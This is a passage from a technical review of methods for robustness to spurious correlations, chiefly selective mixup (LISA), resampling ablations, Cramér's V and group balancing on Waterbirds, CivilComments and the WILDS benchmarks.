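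*SpurLens* (2025) tested multimodal language models on Waterbirds without training them on it, and all of them did worse when the background was misleading. The paper treats this as a sign of spurious correlations learned elsewhere, but warns that the artificial look of the pasted images may also cause errors.

Real domain shifts may involve weaker correlations. *Understanding Domain Generalization* (2024) argues that when training data come from several domains, each with its own misleading patterns, the combination of patterns can be harder to learn than the features that define the label. A network would then be less likely to rely on the misleading patterns. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) planted correlations in medical data and found that methods designed for new domains beat ERM significantly only when the correlation was extreme.

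Yao and colleagues measured the association between label and domain with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), and found that it varies widely across datasets. It is 0.87 for Waterbirds, 0.60 for Colored MNIST and 0.31 for CelebA. Among the WILDS datasets, it is 0.87 for CivilComments and 0.34 for Amazon reviews, but only 0.11 for the satellite images of FMoW, 0.007 for the cell images of RxRx1 and 0.0004 for the hospital scans of Camelyon17.

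## Experiments that keep the pairs but leave out the mixing

A pairing rule determines which images LISA blends and how often each image enters training. If every landbird on land is paired with a waterbird on land, training will use the 56 waterbirds on land about 3,500 times in total per pass through the data, with or without blending. Teney and colleagues isolated the effect of this change in frequency by training on the pairs without blending them. On two of their five datasets, this worked as well as blending or better.

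### What pairing does to the Waterbirds counts

In LISA's pseudocode, each of the 4,795 training images gets one partner, so a pass through the data uses 9,590 images. Under the intra-domain rule, each of the 3,498 landbirds on land gets a waterbird on land as its partner, and each of the 56 waterbirds on land gets a landbird on land. Each of these two groups therefore appears 3,498 + 56 = 3,554 times, which is 37.1% of the total. The two groups with water backgrounds each appear 1,057 + 184 = 1,241 times, or 12.9% of the total.

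Under the intra-label rule, each landbird group appears 3,498 + 184 = 3,682 times (38.4%), and each waterbird group appears 1,057 + 56 = 1,113 times (11.6%). The table also includes two looser rules, calculated the same way. Its last column shows how often the background matches the bird.

| Images used in training | Landbird on land | Waterbird on water | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land | Background matches |
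|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.0% | 22.0% | 3.8% | 1.2% | 95% |
| Different label, any domain | 47.5% | 47.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 95% |
| Different domain, any label | 49.2% | 42.6% | 7.4% | 0.8% | 92% |
| Intra-label LISA | 38.4% | 11.6% | 38.4% | 11.6% | 50% |
| Intra-domain LISA | 37.1% | 12.9% | 12.9% | 37.1% | 50% |
| Group-balanced sampling | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 50% |

Teney and colleagues counted the images that their own runs drew, and their shares agree with these to within two percentage points.

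Both of LISA's pairing rules completely remove the correlation between bird type and background before any blending, whatever the group sizes. Every intra-domain pair has one landbird and one waterbird on the same background, so each background ends up with equal numbers of both. Every intra-label pair shows the same type of bird once on each background. Requiring only that the two examples differ in label, or only that they differ in domain, leaves the correlation almost intact, because most such pairs combine the two large groups.

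LISA's intra-domain pairing makes the labels 50/50 but keeps about three land backgrounds for every water background. Its intra-label pairing makes the backgrounds 50/50 but keeps the original 77/23 split between landbirds and waterbirds, so training still favors predicting "landbird" for ambiguous images. Intra-domain pairing also uses each image in the rarest group, waterbirds on land, about 32 times as often as ERM does, compared with 21 times for group-balanced sampling.

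Blending does not change these shares on average, because the mixing ratio has a mean of one half and so weights both members of a pair equally. The table describes the pseudocode, which Teney and colleagues followed. In their own runs on Waterbirds, Yao and colleagues drew equal batches from every group, so all four shares were already 25%.

### Why pairing across labels evens out the classes

Teney and colleagues prove a general result about the labels. Suppose there are C classes, with shares p₁, …, p_C of the training data, and each example gets a partner from a different class. The theorem compares the class shares of the original data with those of all the examples used, first examples and partners together. It states that the second set of shares has at least as high an *entropy*:

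H(p) = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_C log p_C)

Entropy measures how evenly the examples spread over the classes, and it is highest when all classes are equally common.

The proof assumes that a partner is equally likely to come from any of the other C − 1 classes. Class i then supplies this share of the partners:

p̃ᵢ = (1 − pᵢ) / (C − 1)

Subtracting the equal share 1/C from both sides gives

p̃ᵢ − 1/C = −(pᵢ − 1/C) / (C − 1)

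So a class that is too common among the first examples is too rare among the partners, by the same amount or less. Averaging the two shares gives

½(pᵢ + p̃ᵢ) = 1/C + k(pᵢ − 1/C), with k = (C − 2) / (2(C − 1))

The factor k is at least 0 and less than ½, so the new shares are a weighted average of the old shares and equal shares. Entropy is concave, so a weighted average of two distributions has at least the weighted average of their entropies. Equal shares have the highest possible entropy, so the new shares have at least as much entropy as the old ones.

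With two classes, k is 0 and the new shares are equal. With three classes that make up 80%, 10% and 10% of the data, k is ¼ and the new shares are 45%, 27.5% and 27.5%.

In practice, a program that picks at random among all examples with a different label will pick common classes more often than the proof assumes, so the three-class shares become 48.9%, 25.6% and 25.6%. A short calculation shows that the entropy still cannot fall under this sampling, but the shift is smaller, and very small when there are many classes and none dominates.

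Pairing by label alone is a useful control because it does no resampling. The partners have the same mix of labels and domains as the first examples, so any gain must come from the blending.

### The ablation

Teney and colleagues call their version without mixing *selective sampling*. It picks pairs by the chosen rule, puts both members into the batch as separate examples, and drops half of the examples at random to keep the batch at its usual size. Comparing it with ERM isolates the effect of the sampling, and comparing it with selective mixup isolates the effect of the mixing. The second comparison is not quite exact, because a batch of mixed examples draws on twice as many images.

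The experiments covered the possible pairing rules based on label and domain, with and without mixing, alongside ERM, vanilla mixup and plain resampling by label, domain or group. Results are averages over nine random seeds unless otherwise noted. All baselines were rerun in a single codebase because published scores for supposedly identical methods varied considerably. The shape of the mixing-ratio distribution made little difference, and a constant ratio of 0.5 worked about as well.

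Three of the five datasets come from Wild-Time, the benchmark of data that shift over the years.

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Domain | Score | What blending adds to resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Background | Worst-group accuracy | Nothing |
| CivilComments | Toxic or not | Identity mentioned | Worst-group accuracy | A loss |
| Yearbook | Male or female, from a school portrait | Time period | Worst-period accuracy | A gain, for same-label pairs |
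| arXiv | One of 172 subject categories, from a paper's title | Time period | Worst-period accuracy | A gain |
| MIMIC-Readmission | Whether a patient returns to hospital within 15 days | Time period | Worst-period AUROC | A small gain |

AUROC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so random guessing yields 50%. Most of the results appear only as bar charts, which show the order of the methods more clearly than the size of the gaps between them.

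### Waterbirds and CivilComments

On Waterbirds, vanilla mixup did worse than ERM, and sampling the four groups equally did far better. Of seven pairing rules, intra-domain LISA ranked first and intra-label LISA second, both with and without mixing. Only these two rules remove the correlation between label and domain, and intra-domain LISA also balances the labels. With mixing, the best rule did no better than group-balanced sampling. Teney and colleagues conclude that the improvement on this dataset is entirely due to resampling.

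Mixing hurt performance on CivilComments. Intra-domain pairing was clearly the best of the mixed versions, but the same pairs did even better without mixing. Teney and colleagues also added various kinds of mixing to group-balanced sampling, and no combination beat group-balanced sampling alone.

Intra-label LISA, the rule Yao and colleagues chose for CivilComments, came last of the seven both with and without mixing. A likely reason is that it keeps the original ratio of toxic to non-toxic comments, and Koh and colleagues had already raised worst-group accuracy by 13 points by balancing that ratio. If so, the group-balanced batches that Yao and colleagues drew before pairing probably contributed a lot to their much better result with this rule.

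The paper's conclusion lists CivilComments among the cases where mixing is useful, but its chart shows the unmixed pairs performing better on that dataset.

### Yearbook

The best evidence for mixing comes from Yearbook, where the training portraits date from 1930 to 1970 and the test portraits from 1970 to 2010. Without mixing, only the pairing rules that require different labels beat ERM, as one would expect if the benefit comes from balancing the classes. With mixing, same-label rules did best, significantly better than ERM, and mixing across labels did not help.

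Label-only pairing does not change the class proportions, so its gain must come from the blending. The gain does not seem to come from crossing domains, because in-group mixup, which blends examples from the same period, ranked at least as high as the rules that cross periods. The best result came from sampling the classes equally and then blending same-label pairs, so class balancing and blending complement each other.

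Teney and colleagues also measured how closely the data sampled under each rule resembled the test data, both in class shares and in the images. In most of the nine test periods, accuracy was higher when the match was closer. The relationship was reversed in the first two periods, which they attribute to those periods being less balanced than the training data.

That explanation is incomplete. If matching the test classes were what raised accuracy, sampling the classes evenly should have lowered it in less balanced periods, and a closer match would still have gone with higher accuracy. The exception matters because the second period is the hardest of the nine, with accuracies of about 65% to 68%, so it probably determines the worst-period score used to rank the methods.

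### arXiv and MIMIC-Readmission

On the arXiv dataset, vanilla mixup clearly beat ERM, and every form of selective mixup did very well. Training on the selected pairs without mixing them also beat ERM, and the selection rules ranked in a similar order with or without mixing. Mixing raised accuracy by a roughly constant amount over sampling alone, as expected if the two effects were independent.

More balance did not always help here. Sampling all 172 categories equally did so much harm that the result fell outside the chart's range, because the test categories are nearly as uneven as the training ones. Sampling the time periods equally, which also evens out the categories but to a lesser degree, worked much better.

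To check that class shares were responsible, Teney and colleagues trained a model on unmixed data resampled so that its class shares matched those of the test set. This couldn't be done in practice, since nobody would know those shares in advance, but it is a good test of the explanation. The model's accuracy was almost exactly what the trend among the other unmixed versions predicted. On this dataset's papers from the training years, models trained on unmixed pairs did much better than those trained on blends.

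The MIMIC-Readmission data are easier to follow because they have only two classes. Patients who were not readmitted make up 78.2% of the training data and 66.5% of the test data. Pairing across labels brings their share to 50%, as class-balanced sampling does, and the two methods performed equally well. Mixing the pairs performed slightly better than either.

The best results came from drawing one member of each pair from the original data and the other from class-balanced data, which gives a majority share of 64.3%, close to that of the test set. With this sampling, mixing the pairs made almost no difference. Mixing may therefore help only when the sampling is not well chosen.

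This experiment has two weaknesses. Its scores lie between about 52% and 57%, barely above chance. Also, AUROC does not depend on how common each class is in the test data, so matching the test shares would not by itself raise it. The extra weight on returning patients may instead have helped the model learn what distinguishes them. Teney and colleagues did repair the benchmark by replacing both the model and the measure, after finding that the original model was less accurate than one that always predicts the majority class.

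### Regression toward the mean, and a test that reverses it

Teney and colleagues use "regression toward the mean" to describe datasets whose classes are more evenly balanced at test time than in training. The phrase comes from statistics, where it means that extreme measurements tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. Pairing across labels makes the training classes more balanced, so it brings their proportions closer to those in the test data only if the test classes are also more balanced.

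All five datasets meet this condition. In the three Wild-Time datasets, the later data happen to be more balanced. On Waterbirds and CivilComments, the measure creates the shift, because worst-group accuracy does not weight groups by size.

Such a shift may not occur in practice. A hospital might train a model on records in which 30% of patients have a disease, because researchers sought out cases, and then use it to screen a population in which 2% have it. Pairing across labels would raise that 30% to 50%, moving the training data further from the population being screened.

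Teney and colleagues tested this prediction by swapping Yearbook's training and test periods, so that the classes became less balanced at test time instead of more. The methods that had helped in the original direction became harmful. This is stronger evidence than the correlations, because the prediction could have failed and would not follow from any account based on blending alone.

This evidence still comes from only one dataset, and swapping the years changes the class balance and also requires the model to generalize from modern portraits to old ones. Teney and colleagues also say the reversal applies to the methods that had helped, and they make no exception for same-label mixing. If same-label mixing failed too, the class balance cannot be the reason, because same-label pairs leave it unchanged.

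### How far the result reaches

The clearest results, on Waterbirds and CivilComments, come from linear classifiers trained on the fixed outputs of a pretrained network. For CivilComments that network was BERT-tiny, which has two layers and represents each word with 128 numbers. A fixed network cannot learn new features from blended examples, so mixing can have little effect in this set-up. The set-up is also close to the linear model in which balancing alone matched LISA.

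Teney and colleagues repeated some experiments while training the whole network and found similar results. On Waterbirds, they repeated only ERM, group-balanced sampling, and the intra-domain rule with and without mixing. On CivilComments, they repeated more methods but used a single seed. For the arXiv dataset, they trained on a random tenth of the data, after confirming on a few experiments that this gave similar results.

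They also chose the five datasets because selective mixup had already helped on them. They acknowledge in the 2023 preprint that this kept them from fully testing what happens when the classes do not become more even. For the same reason, they can't conclude from these results how often resampling explains such gains in general. Yao and colleagues used label-only pairing on datasets such as Camelyon17, FMoW and RxRx1. That pairing does no resampling, so resampling does not explain LISA's results on those datasets.

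The wording of the claim softened between the preprint and the version published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2024.

| | 2023 preprint | ICML 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the gains that resampling explains (abstract) | "much" | "some" |
| How often unmixed pairs match the blends | "often" | "sometimes" |
| Role of resampling | "main driver" | "a cause" |
| Reversed Yearbook test | Appendix | Main text |

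The five datasets and the main findings are the same in both versions, and one figure caption in the ICML version still has "much". "Some" fits the evidence better, because resampling accounts for all of the gain on two datasets and part of it on the other three. *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) cites the result in similarly moderate terms, as showing that resampling often performs nearly as well as mixing.

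### Later tests

Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) come closest to a replication in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, which studies text classifiers trained on documents from two sources. The positive label is four times as common in one source as in the other in the training data, and the pattern is reversed in the test data. They tuned each method with 16 random searches and then ran it with five seeds.

| Worst-group accuracy | Drug abuse in clinical notes | Death in hospital | Hate speech | Average |
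|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 83% | 37% | 51% | 57% |
| Vanilla mixup | 84% | 37% | 52% | 58% |
| LISA | 87% | 42% | 56% | 62% |
| Repeating examples from rare groups | 87% | 47% | 58% | 64% |
| Discarding examples from common groups | 87% | 47% | 61% | 65% |

LISA came third of 18 methods, behind only the two simplest. Tan and colleagues credit balanced sampling for its success. In their training data, both labels and both sources are equally common overall, and the four groups make up 40%, 40%, 10% and 10% of the examples. Either LISA rule pairs a 40% group with a 10% group, which brings every group to 25%. LISA's sampling is therefore the same as group-balanced sampling, and the two methods differ mostly in LISA's blending, which added nothing on average. The gaps of two or three points are smaller than the spread between seeds on most of these datasets, so they do not show that blending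 reduced accuracy.

*Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (Halevy, Hou and Badrinath, 2024) supports the idea that balancing can backfire. The study used census data to predict people's employment and income, with 40 datasets for each task covering ten US states and four years. One method balances each batch between a minority group and everyone else, without mixing. Another draws balanced batches for each label and also blends same-label pairs across the group boundary, much like intra-label LISA. Each method was scored by its average improvement over ordinary training on two measures: accuracy, with both labels counting equally, and how well the predicted probabilities match actual frequencies in the worst-off group.

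They repeated this for five choices of minority groups on both tasks. In eight of the ten cases, the scores with and without blending were within 0.4 points of each other. In nine of the ten, both methods did worse than ordinary training, by between 2 and 12 points. Vanilla mixup, which does no balancing, improved on ordinary training in nine cases. The test records came from the same states and years as the training records, so resampling could not benefit from a shift towards balance. Teney and colleagues' explanation predicts poor results in this situation, although a measure based on predicted probabilities is also unusually sensitive to changes in the training mix.

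Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025) provide the strongest counterexample in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*. They argue that upweighting rare examples mainly changes a network's last layer and leaves its internal representations unchanged. If they are right, experiments on fixed features would miss the main benefit of mixing.

Like Just Mix Once, InterpoLL uses another classifier's mistakes to find exceptions. It then blends the main network's representations of an ordinary example and an exception with the same label, giving the exception a random weight between 0 and ½. It also trains on the exceptions unmixed. With a full-sized BERT and five seeds, InterpoLL reached 73.9% accuracy on the minority groups of CivilComments, compared with 63.5% for ERM, 69.5% for Group DRO and 69.9% for JTT. On a test set designed to defeat shortcuts learned from MultiNLI, InterpoLL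 scored 75.6% and Group DRO 72.5%.

InterpoLL also gives the exceptions more weight in training. They have an average weight of 25% in each blend, so if they make up 5% of the data, their share of the total weight rises to 5% + 0.95 × 25%, or about 29%. Korakakis and colleagues' main comparison doesn't include a version that gives the same exceptions this weight without blending. The closest substitute is JTT, which repeats exceptions unmixed, but at its own rate. InterpoLL's four-point lead over JTT on CivilComments is some evidence that blending helps when the whole network can learn from it.

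## Grouping by label, by domain or by both: what direct comparisons show

Selective mixup, group-balanced sampling and Group DRO all group the training examples by label, by domain or by both, and this choice can determine whether a method helps. On CivilComments, two teams each compared sampling the labels equally with equally sampling four groups defined by the label and a yes-or-no variable about identities. Adding this variable raised worst-group accuracy by 4.5 points in Idrissi and colleagues' experiments and lowered it by 3.0 points in Koh and colleagues' experiments.

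### LISA's two rules, run separately

Yao and colleagues ran each of LISA's two rules alone on Colored MNIST, Waterbirds and CelebA, with three random seeds, and published the results only as a bar chart. Both rules contributed to LISA's accuracy, and intra-domain LISA (same domain, different label) did slightly better than intra-label LISA (same label, different domain).

In these experiments, Teney and colleagues drew equal batches from all four groups, so both rules trained on the same mix of images. The small gap between the rules must therefore come from the blending or from chance, not from how often each kind of image appeared. When they let the rules change those frequencies too, intra-domain LISA again did better on Waterbirds, and by a much larger margin on CivilComments.

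Yao and colleagues take their result as support for their rule of thumb, which favors intra-domain mixing when domain and label are strongly correlated, and intra-label mixing when the correlation is weak or there are many domains. Checking this requires looking more closely at Cramér's V, which they use to measure the association between domain and label.

### Cramér's V

Cramér's V compares the size of each group with the size it would have if label and domain were independent:

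χ² = sum over all groups of (k − k̃)² / k̃

V = √( χ² / (N × min(|Y| − 1, |D| − 1)) )

N is the total number of examples, |Y| the number of labels and |D| the number of domains. For each group, k is the number of examples it contains, and k̃ is the number expected if label and domain were independent, which is the label's total times the domain's total, divided by N. The calculation for Waterbirds follows.

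| Group | Images | Expected if independent | (k − k̃)² / k̃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,729 | 217 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 953 | 620 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 825 | 717 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 288 | 2,053 |

The last column adds up to about 3,607. With two labels and two domains the minimum is 1, so V = √(3,607 / 4,795) = 0.867.

V is a poor predictor of how badly ordinary training (ERM) will fail. Waterbirds has the strongest association of the three datasets, yet ERM's worst-group accuracy was highest there, at 63.7%, compared with 47.8% on CelebA (V = 0.307) and 0% on Colored MNIST (V = 0.600). CelebA's V is low because its dark-haired majority is split almost evenly by gender, but blond men make up only 0.9% of its photographs, a smaller share than waterbirds on land have in Waterbirds.

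### Testing the rule of thumb

The next table sorts LISA's nine datasets by the V that Yao and colleagues report.

| Dataset | Reported V | Training domains | Pairs LISA used |
|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | 0.872 | 8 overlapping identities | Intra-label |
| Waterbirds | 0.867 | 2 | Both rules |
| Colored MNIST | 0.600 | 2 | Both rules |
| MetaShift | 0.493 | 4 | Intra-label or label-only |
| Amazon | 0.338 | 1,252 | Intra-label or label-only |
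| CelebA | 0.307 | 2 | Both rules |
| FMoW | 0.111 | Up to 55 | Label-only |
| RxRx1 | 0.007 | 33 | Label-only |
| Camelyon17 | 0.0004 | 3 | Label-only |

LISA used both rules on the datasets with two domains and only same-label pairs on those with more. No cut-off in V separates these two groups of datasets. CivilComments has the highest V, but LISA used only same-label pairs on it, and LISA used both rules on CelebA even though its V is lower than Amazon's.

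At least two of the reported values look wrong, however. For CivilComments, a V of 0.87 would require comments about some identities to be nearly all toxic and comments about others to be almost never toxic. In the test set counts from Koh and colleagues, the toxic share ranges from 9% for comments that mention Christians to 32% for those that mention Black people, and V calculated from these counts is 0.19. This calculation counts a comment once for every identity it mentions, but the overlap cannot explain the difference. If the training comments are instead split by whether they mention any identity, the counts from Idrissi and colleagues give a V of 0.13. One possible cause of the high value is a definition of "domain" that includes the label, which would push V towards 1. In their overview, Koh and colleagues list 16 domains for this dataset, one for each combination of identity and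 label.

MetaShift's reported V of 0.493 is also puzzling. The setting determines the animal in the main experiment, so V should be exactly 1. That figure may describe another version of the data. Either way, LISA could mix only same-label pairs in that experiment.

With these corrections, the rule of thumb fits the table better. CivilComments drops below CelebA, and Amazon is the only remaining case where a fairly strong association went with same-label pairs. But Amazon has 1,252 domains, and under the rule, having many domains favors intra-label mixing. The two halves of the rule can conflict, and it does not specify which takes priority, so it is hard to imagine a dataset that would refute it. A real test would try both kinds of mixing on datasets that differ in one respect at a time, but Yao and colleagues report separate results only for the three datasets with two domains.

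V has other limits as a guide to choosing a rule. It tends to be too high when domains are small. Even if Amazon's star ratings had nothing to do with the reviewer, chance alone would produce a V of about 0.07. A V near zero can also reflect how someone assembled the data. For example, Koh and colleagues balanced tumor and normal tissue in Camelyon17, and each experimental batch in RxRx1 has one image per treatment. This balance doesn't rule out misleading patterns that nobody recorded as a domain.

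### CivilComments under several groupings

The baselines in WILDS share a dataset, a model (DistilBERT) and 16 scoring groups, but differ in their training groups. Koh and colleagues first grouped comments by label alone, then by label and whether the comment mentions Black people. Both reweighted models sample their groups equally, and CORAL and IRM use the same sampling and add their penalties.

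| Method | Training groups | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 92.2% | 56.0 ± 3.6% |
| Reweighting | Label | 89.8% | 69.2 ± 0.9% |
| Group DRO | Label | 90.2% | 69.1 ± 1.8% |
| Reweighting | Label × Black | 89.2% | 66.2 ± 1.2% |
| CORAL | Label × Black | 88.7% | 65.6 ± 1.3% |
| IRM | Label × Black | 88.8% | 66.3 ± 2.1% |
| Group DRO | Label × Black | 89.9% | 70.0 ± 2.0% |

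Grouping by label provides nearly all of the gain. Adding the identity to the grouping lowers worst-group accuracy by three points for reweighting and raises it by less than one point for Group DRO, which is well within the spread between seeds.

Koh and colleagues had good reason to pick this identity, since among non-toxic comments, the model trained with Group DRO on labels was least accurate on those that mention Black people (72.2%). The new grouping raised that accuracy slightly but lowered it for other groups, such as non-toxic comments that mention LGBTQ people. It also could not directly address the label-grouped model's lowest accuracy overall, which was on toxic comments that mention Christians (69.2%). The reweighting is extreme, because comments that mention Black people are less than 4% of the training data but become half of the sampled examples when the four groups are sampled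 equally.

Koh and colleagues also ran Group DRO with 512 groups, one for each combination of the label and the eight identities. It performed about as well as the versions with coarser groups.

These groupings affect how LISA compares with its CivilComments baselines, because Yao and colleagues reuse the WILDS figures for those baselines. Upweighting, which scored 69.2%, uses no identities, and Group DRO, which scored 70.0%, uses one. LISA scored 72.6%, with all eight identities listed as its domains. Its lead may therefore come partly from richer group information, although the 512-group result suggests that Group DRO, at least, would not have gained much from it.

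### Balancing classes or balancing groups

Idrissi and colleagues made the most systematic comparison. On four datasets, they balanced either the classes alone or the groups. They did each in two ways, by sampling equally from every class or group and by discarding examples until the classes or groups were the same size. They ran every combination of settings five times. For CivilComments, they defined the groups by the label and whether a comment mentions any of the eight identities.

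| Worst-group accuracy | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| Classes sampled equally | 82.9% | 86.1% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 76.2% |
| Groups sampled equally | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| Classes cut to equal size | 79.9% | 82.4% | 64.9% | 51.2% | 69.6% |
| Groups cut to equal size | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |

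Group balancing did better than class balancing in all eight comparisons. With equal sampling, its advantage was about 1.5 points on three datasets and 4.5 on CivilComments, and class balancing alone achieved a little over half of group balancing's average gain over ERM.

When the method discards data, the grouping matters far more. Cutting the Waterbirds classes to equal size keeps all 1,113 waterbirds and the same number of landbirds. This removes more than half the data, but the background still matches the bird in 95% of the remaining 2,226 images, and accuracy falls below ERM's. Cutting the groups to equal size leaves only 224 images, but the background no longer predicts the bird, and the model reaches 89.1%.

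MultiNLI's three classes are already almost equal, so cutting them to the same size removes only 309 of 206,175 examples. Yet the table shows accuracy 2.7 points below ERM's after this cut. Tuning and chance can evidently produce gaps that large, so no single gap of 1.5 points is convincing, even if all of them favor groups.

The 20-point gap on CivilComments is suspicious for a different reason. The two reduced datasets are similar in size (61,030 and 50,924 comments) and differ only slightly in content. Balancing the groups raises the share of non-toxic comments that mention an identity from 38% to 50%, and lowers the share of toxic comments that do from 58% to 50%. It would be surprising if these changes alone took a model from 51.2% to 71.8%. Teney and colleagues report duplicated data and inconsistent preprocessing in the code for this dataset, which may have affected the comparison.

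The choice of identity variable probably explains much of the conflict with the WILDS result. About 40% of the training comments mention some identity, so sampling comments with and without an identity equally changes the data only modestly and helps all eight identities, whereas singling out one rare identity changes the data drastically and helps only that one. The models and tuning also differed, so this explanation is not a controlled finding.

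The advantage of grouping also depends on having group labels in the validation data. When Idrissi and colleagues chose models by average instead of worst-group validation accuracy, the average worst-group accuracy from sampling groups equally fell to 61.2%, below the 63.1% from sampling classes equally. Cutting the groups to equal size did best, at 68.4%.

### Overlapping domains and very small ones

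Because identities overlap in CivilComments, anyone applying LISA must decide when two comments share a domain. A comment about Black Christians and one about Christian women share a domain if one common identity is enough, but not if all eight identities must match. About 60% of the training comments mention none of the identities, and the user must also decide whether to treat those as a ninth domain or leave them out of the pairing. Koh and colleagues suggest adapting existing methods to overlapping groups, since the methods were designed for groups that do not overlap.

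Matching on all eight identities removes the ambiguity but creates 512 groups, most of them small. The two groups of comments that mention no identity hold 60% of the data. The other 510 average about 212 comments each, and a rare combination may have none.

Other datasets have the same difficulty to varying degrees:

- FMoW has 62 labels and up to 55 combinations of year and region in training, or about 23 images per group. Africa and Oceania supply far fewer images than the other regions, so many of their groups must be smaller still.
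- Amazon has about 196 reviews per reviewer. Someone who only ever gives five stars has no intra-domain partner for any review.
- In RxRx1, with its single image per treatment in each batch, an image has over a thousand intra-domain partners, but in-group mixup could pair it only with itself.

Small domains limit intra-domain mixing and in-group mixup much more than intra-label mixing, which can draw a partner from any other domain. This is a practical reason to use intra-label mixing when there are many domains, as the rule of thumb recommends, and it holds however strong the correlation is.

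### Training on one grouping, scoring on another

FMoW's score is accuracy in the worst-performing region of the world, but the WILDS baselines used years as their training domains. None of them beat ERM, which had a worst-region accuracy of 32.3%, compared with 31.7% for CORAL, 30.8% for Group DRO and 30.0% for IRM. The worst region was always Africa. Yao and colleagues list the same four figures in their comparison with LISA, so LISA's competitors on this dataset were balancing years rather than the regions that determined the score.

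Crasto and Rolf (2025), in *Latent Domain Modeling Improves Robustness to Geographic Shifts*, used continents as the training domains instead. The order of the methods reversed, with ERM scoring 47.6%, IRM 48.4%, CORAL 49.4% and Group DRO 50.0%. All the scores are higher because Crasto and Rolf started from a much larger pretrained image model, so the two sets of results differ in more than the grouping. Group DRO's 2.4-point lead over ERM is only about twice the standard error of either score.

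Matching the training groups to the scoring groups did not make Group DRO better than ERM on their other datasets. On PovertyMap, where both the domains and the score separate urban from rural areas, the worst-group correlation between predicted and true wealth was 0.45 for ERM and 0.41 for Group DRO. Group DRO also trailed ERM when Crasto and Rolf classified species and grouped photographs by biome (51.5% against 53.1%), and it tied with ERM on photographs from American towns and countryside.

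Results on FMoW suggest why even grouping by the right regions may help little. On test images from the training years, ERM was right 69.1% of the time in Africa, more often than in Asia, Europe or the Americas. Its accuracy in Africa fell to 32.3% only in later years. A method such as Group DRO, which upweights groups with high training loss, would therefore probably give Africa little extra weight. Koh and colleagues note that the large gap between regions arises only when time and region shift together, so grouping by either one alone doesn't capture the problem.

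Crasto and Rolf argue that hard boundaries between regions are part of the difficulty, since places on either side of a boundary may be alike and places within a continent may differ. They replaced the domain labels inside their models with a learned function of latitude and longitude. This raised worst-region accuracy on FMoW by 0.9 to 4.1 points in all four of their designs when they used an existing location model pretrained on geotagged photographs. When they trained the location model from scratch, accuracy rose in two designs and fell in two. Some of the benefit therefore seems to come from what the location model learned about places in pretraining rather than from dropping the boundaries.

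### One name for several groupings

Readers can easily miss these differences because the names of methods hide them. "Intra-label LISA" can mean either the strict rule or label-only pairing, an ambiguity that begins with Yao and colleagues, whose conclusion calls for a study of "domain-free" intra-label LISA. Teney and colleagues avoid the name for this reason. (They cite the WILDS paper for the stricter meaning, presumably by mistake for the LISA paper, since WILDS came first.)

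On Waterbirds, pairing examples that share a label but differ in domain produces almost entirely different training data from pairing by label alone. The stricter rule always combines a land background with a water background, while fewer than one in ten label-only pairs do, because most birds of each type appear on the same background.

"Upweighting" has the same problem. In the LISA paper's results, it refers to balancing four groups on Waterbirds but only two labels on CivilComments. "Group DRO" on CivilComments can use groups based on one identity, as in WILDS, or on any identity, as in the experiments by Idrissi and colleagues. The two versions score almost the same, 70.0% and 69.9%.

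### Wrong groups and inferred groups

The groups discussed so far were recorded accurately, though they were not always the most useful ones. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) reviews earlier work on faulty groups and finds that methods are sensitive to them, but that each study examined only one kind of fault and one method. In one of those studies, Group DRO failed because the groups did not line up with the spurious correlation. Suppose a Waterbirds group contained all 56 waterbirds on land and 500 waterbirds on water. Raising that group's weight would mostly give more weight to waterbirds on water, so the background would still be a good predictor of the label. The review calls the groups in that study somewhat unrealistic, so it is unclear how often this failure would occur in practice.

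Inferred groups do not require group labelling but may be wrong in the same way. ProME splits the training data by how clearly each example belongs to its class. Wang and colleagues compared a split based on the network being trained with one based on a separate, frozen network, keeping the criterion and the penalty the same. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9% with the first and 69.0% with the second. When they refitted the last layer of both networks on validation data balanced by the true groups, the scores rose to 90.3% and 90.6%, which eliminated the first split's roughly ten-point advantage.

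The signal used to make the split can also matter. In a variant that used some true group labels, splitting by class margin gave 90.3% on Waterbirds, compared with 86.8% for splitting by ERM's loss. The difference was under two points on Colored MNIST and about half a point on CelebA, less than the spread between runs.

Wang and colleagues also prove that the error on the true groups is at most the error on the inferred groups plus a penalty, ρ. This penalty is the largest distance between any true group and the inferred group most like it, on a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap). They do not estimate ρ, but the group sizes in Waterbirds give a lower limit. Each inferred group is half the training set, about 2,400 images, so the 56 waterbirds on land can make up at most 2.3% of it. ρ is therefore at least 0.977, and the proof cannot guarantee a worst-group accuracy above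 2.3%. The method's success on Waterbirds cannot be explained by its two inferred groups resembling the true ones.

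## Results on the WILDS datasets

The WILDS datasets contain shifts that arose in practice, such as a new hospital or a later year, rather than ones that researchers created. Yao and colleagues tested LISA on five of the ten datasets. It beat ERM on all five, by margins ranging from almost 17 points on CivilComments to less than one point on Amazon. On three of the five, LISA neither rebalanced the data nor used domain labels.

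### How the benchmark works

Koh and colleagues chose the WILDS datasets by three criteria. The shift had to substantially lower the accuracy of ordinary training, it had to reflect a realistic use of the model, and the training data had to come from several recorded domains to give methods something to learn from. They also examined data on self-driving cars and Yelp reviews but left them out because the shifts caused no appreciable drop in accuracy. WILDS therefore tests how well methods handle harmful shifts and can't be used to estimate how common such shifts are.

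In the WILDS datasets that test models on new domains, the validation and test sets come from different domains, none of which appear in the training set. In Camelyon17, for example, the training images come from three hospitals, the validation images from a fourth and the test images from a fifth. Developers use the fourth hospital's images to choose settings and decide when to stop training, so they do not tune on the test hospital.

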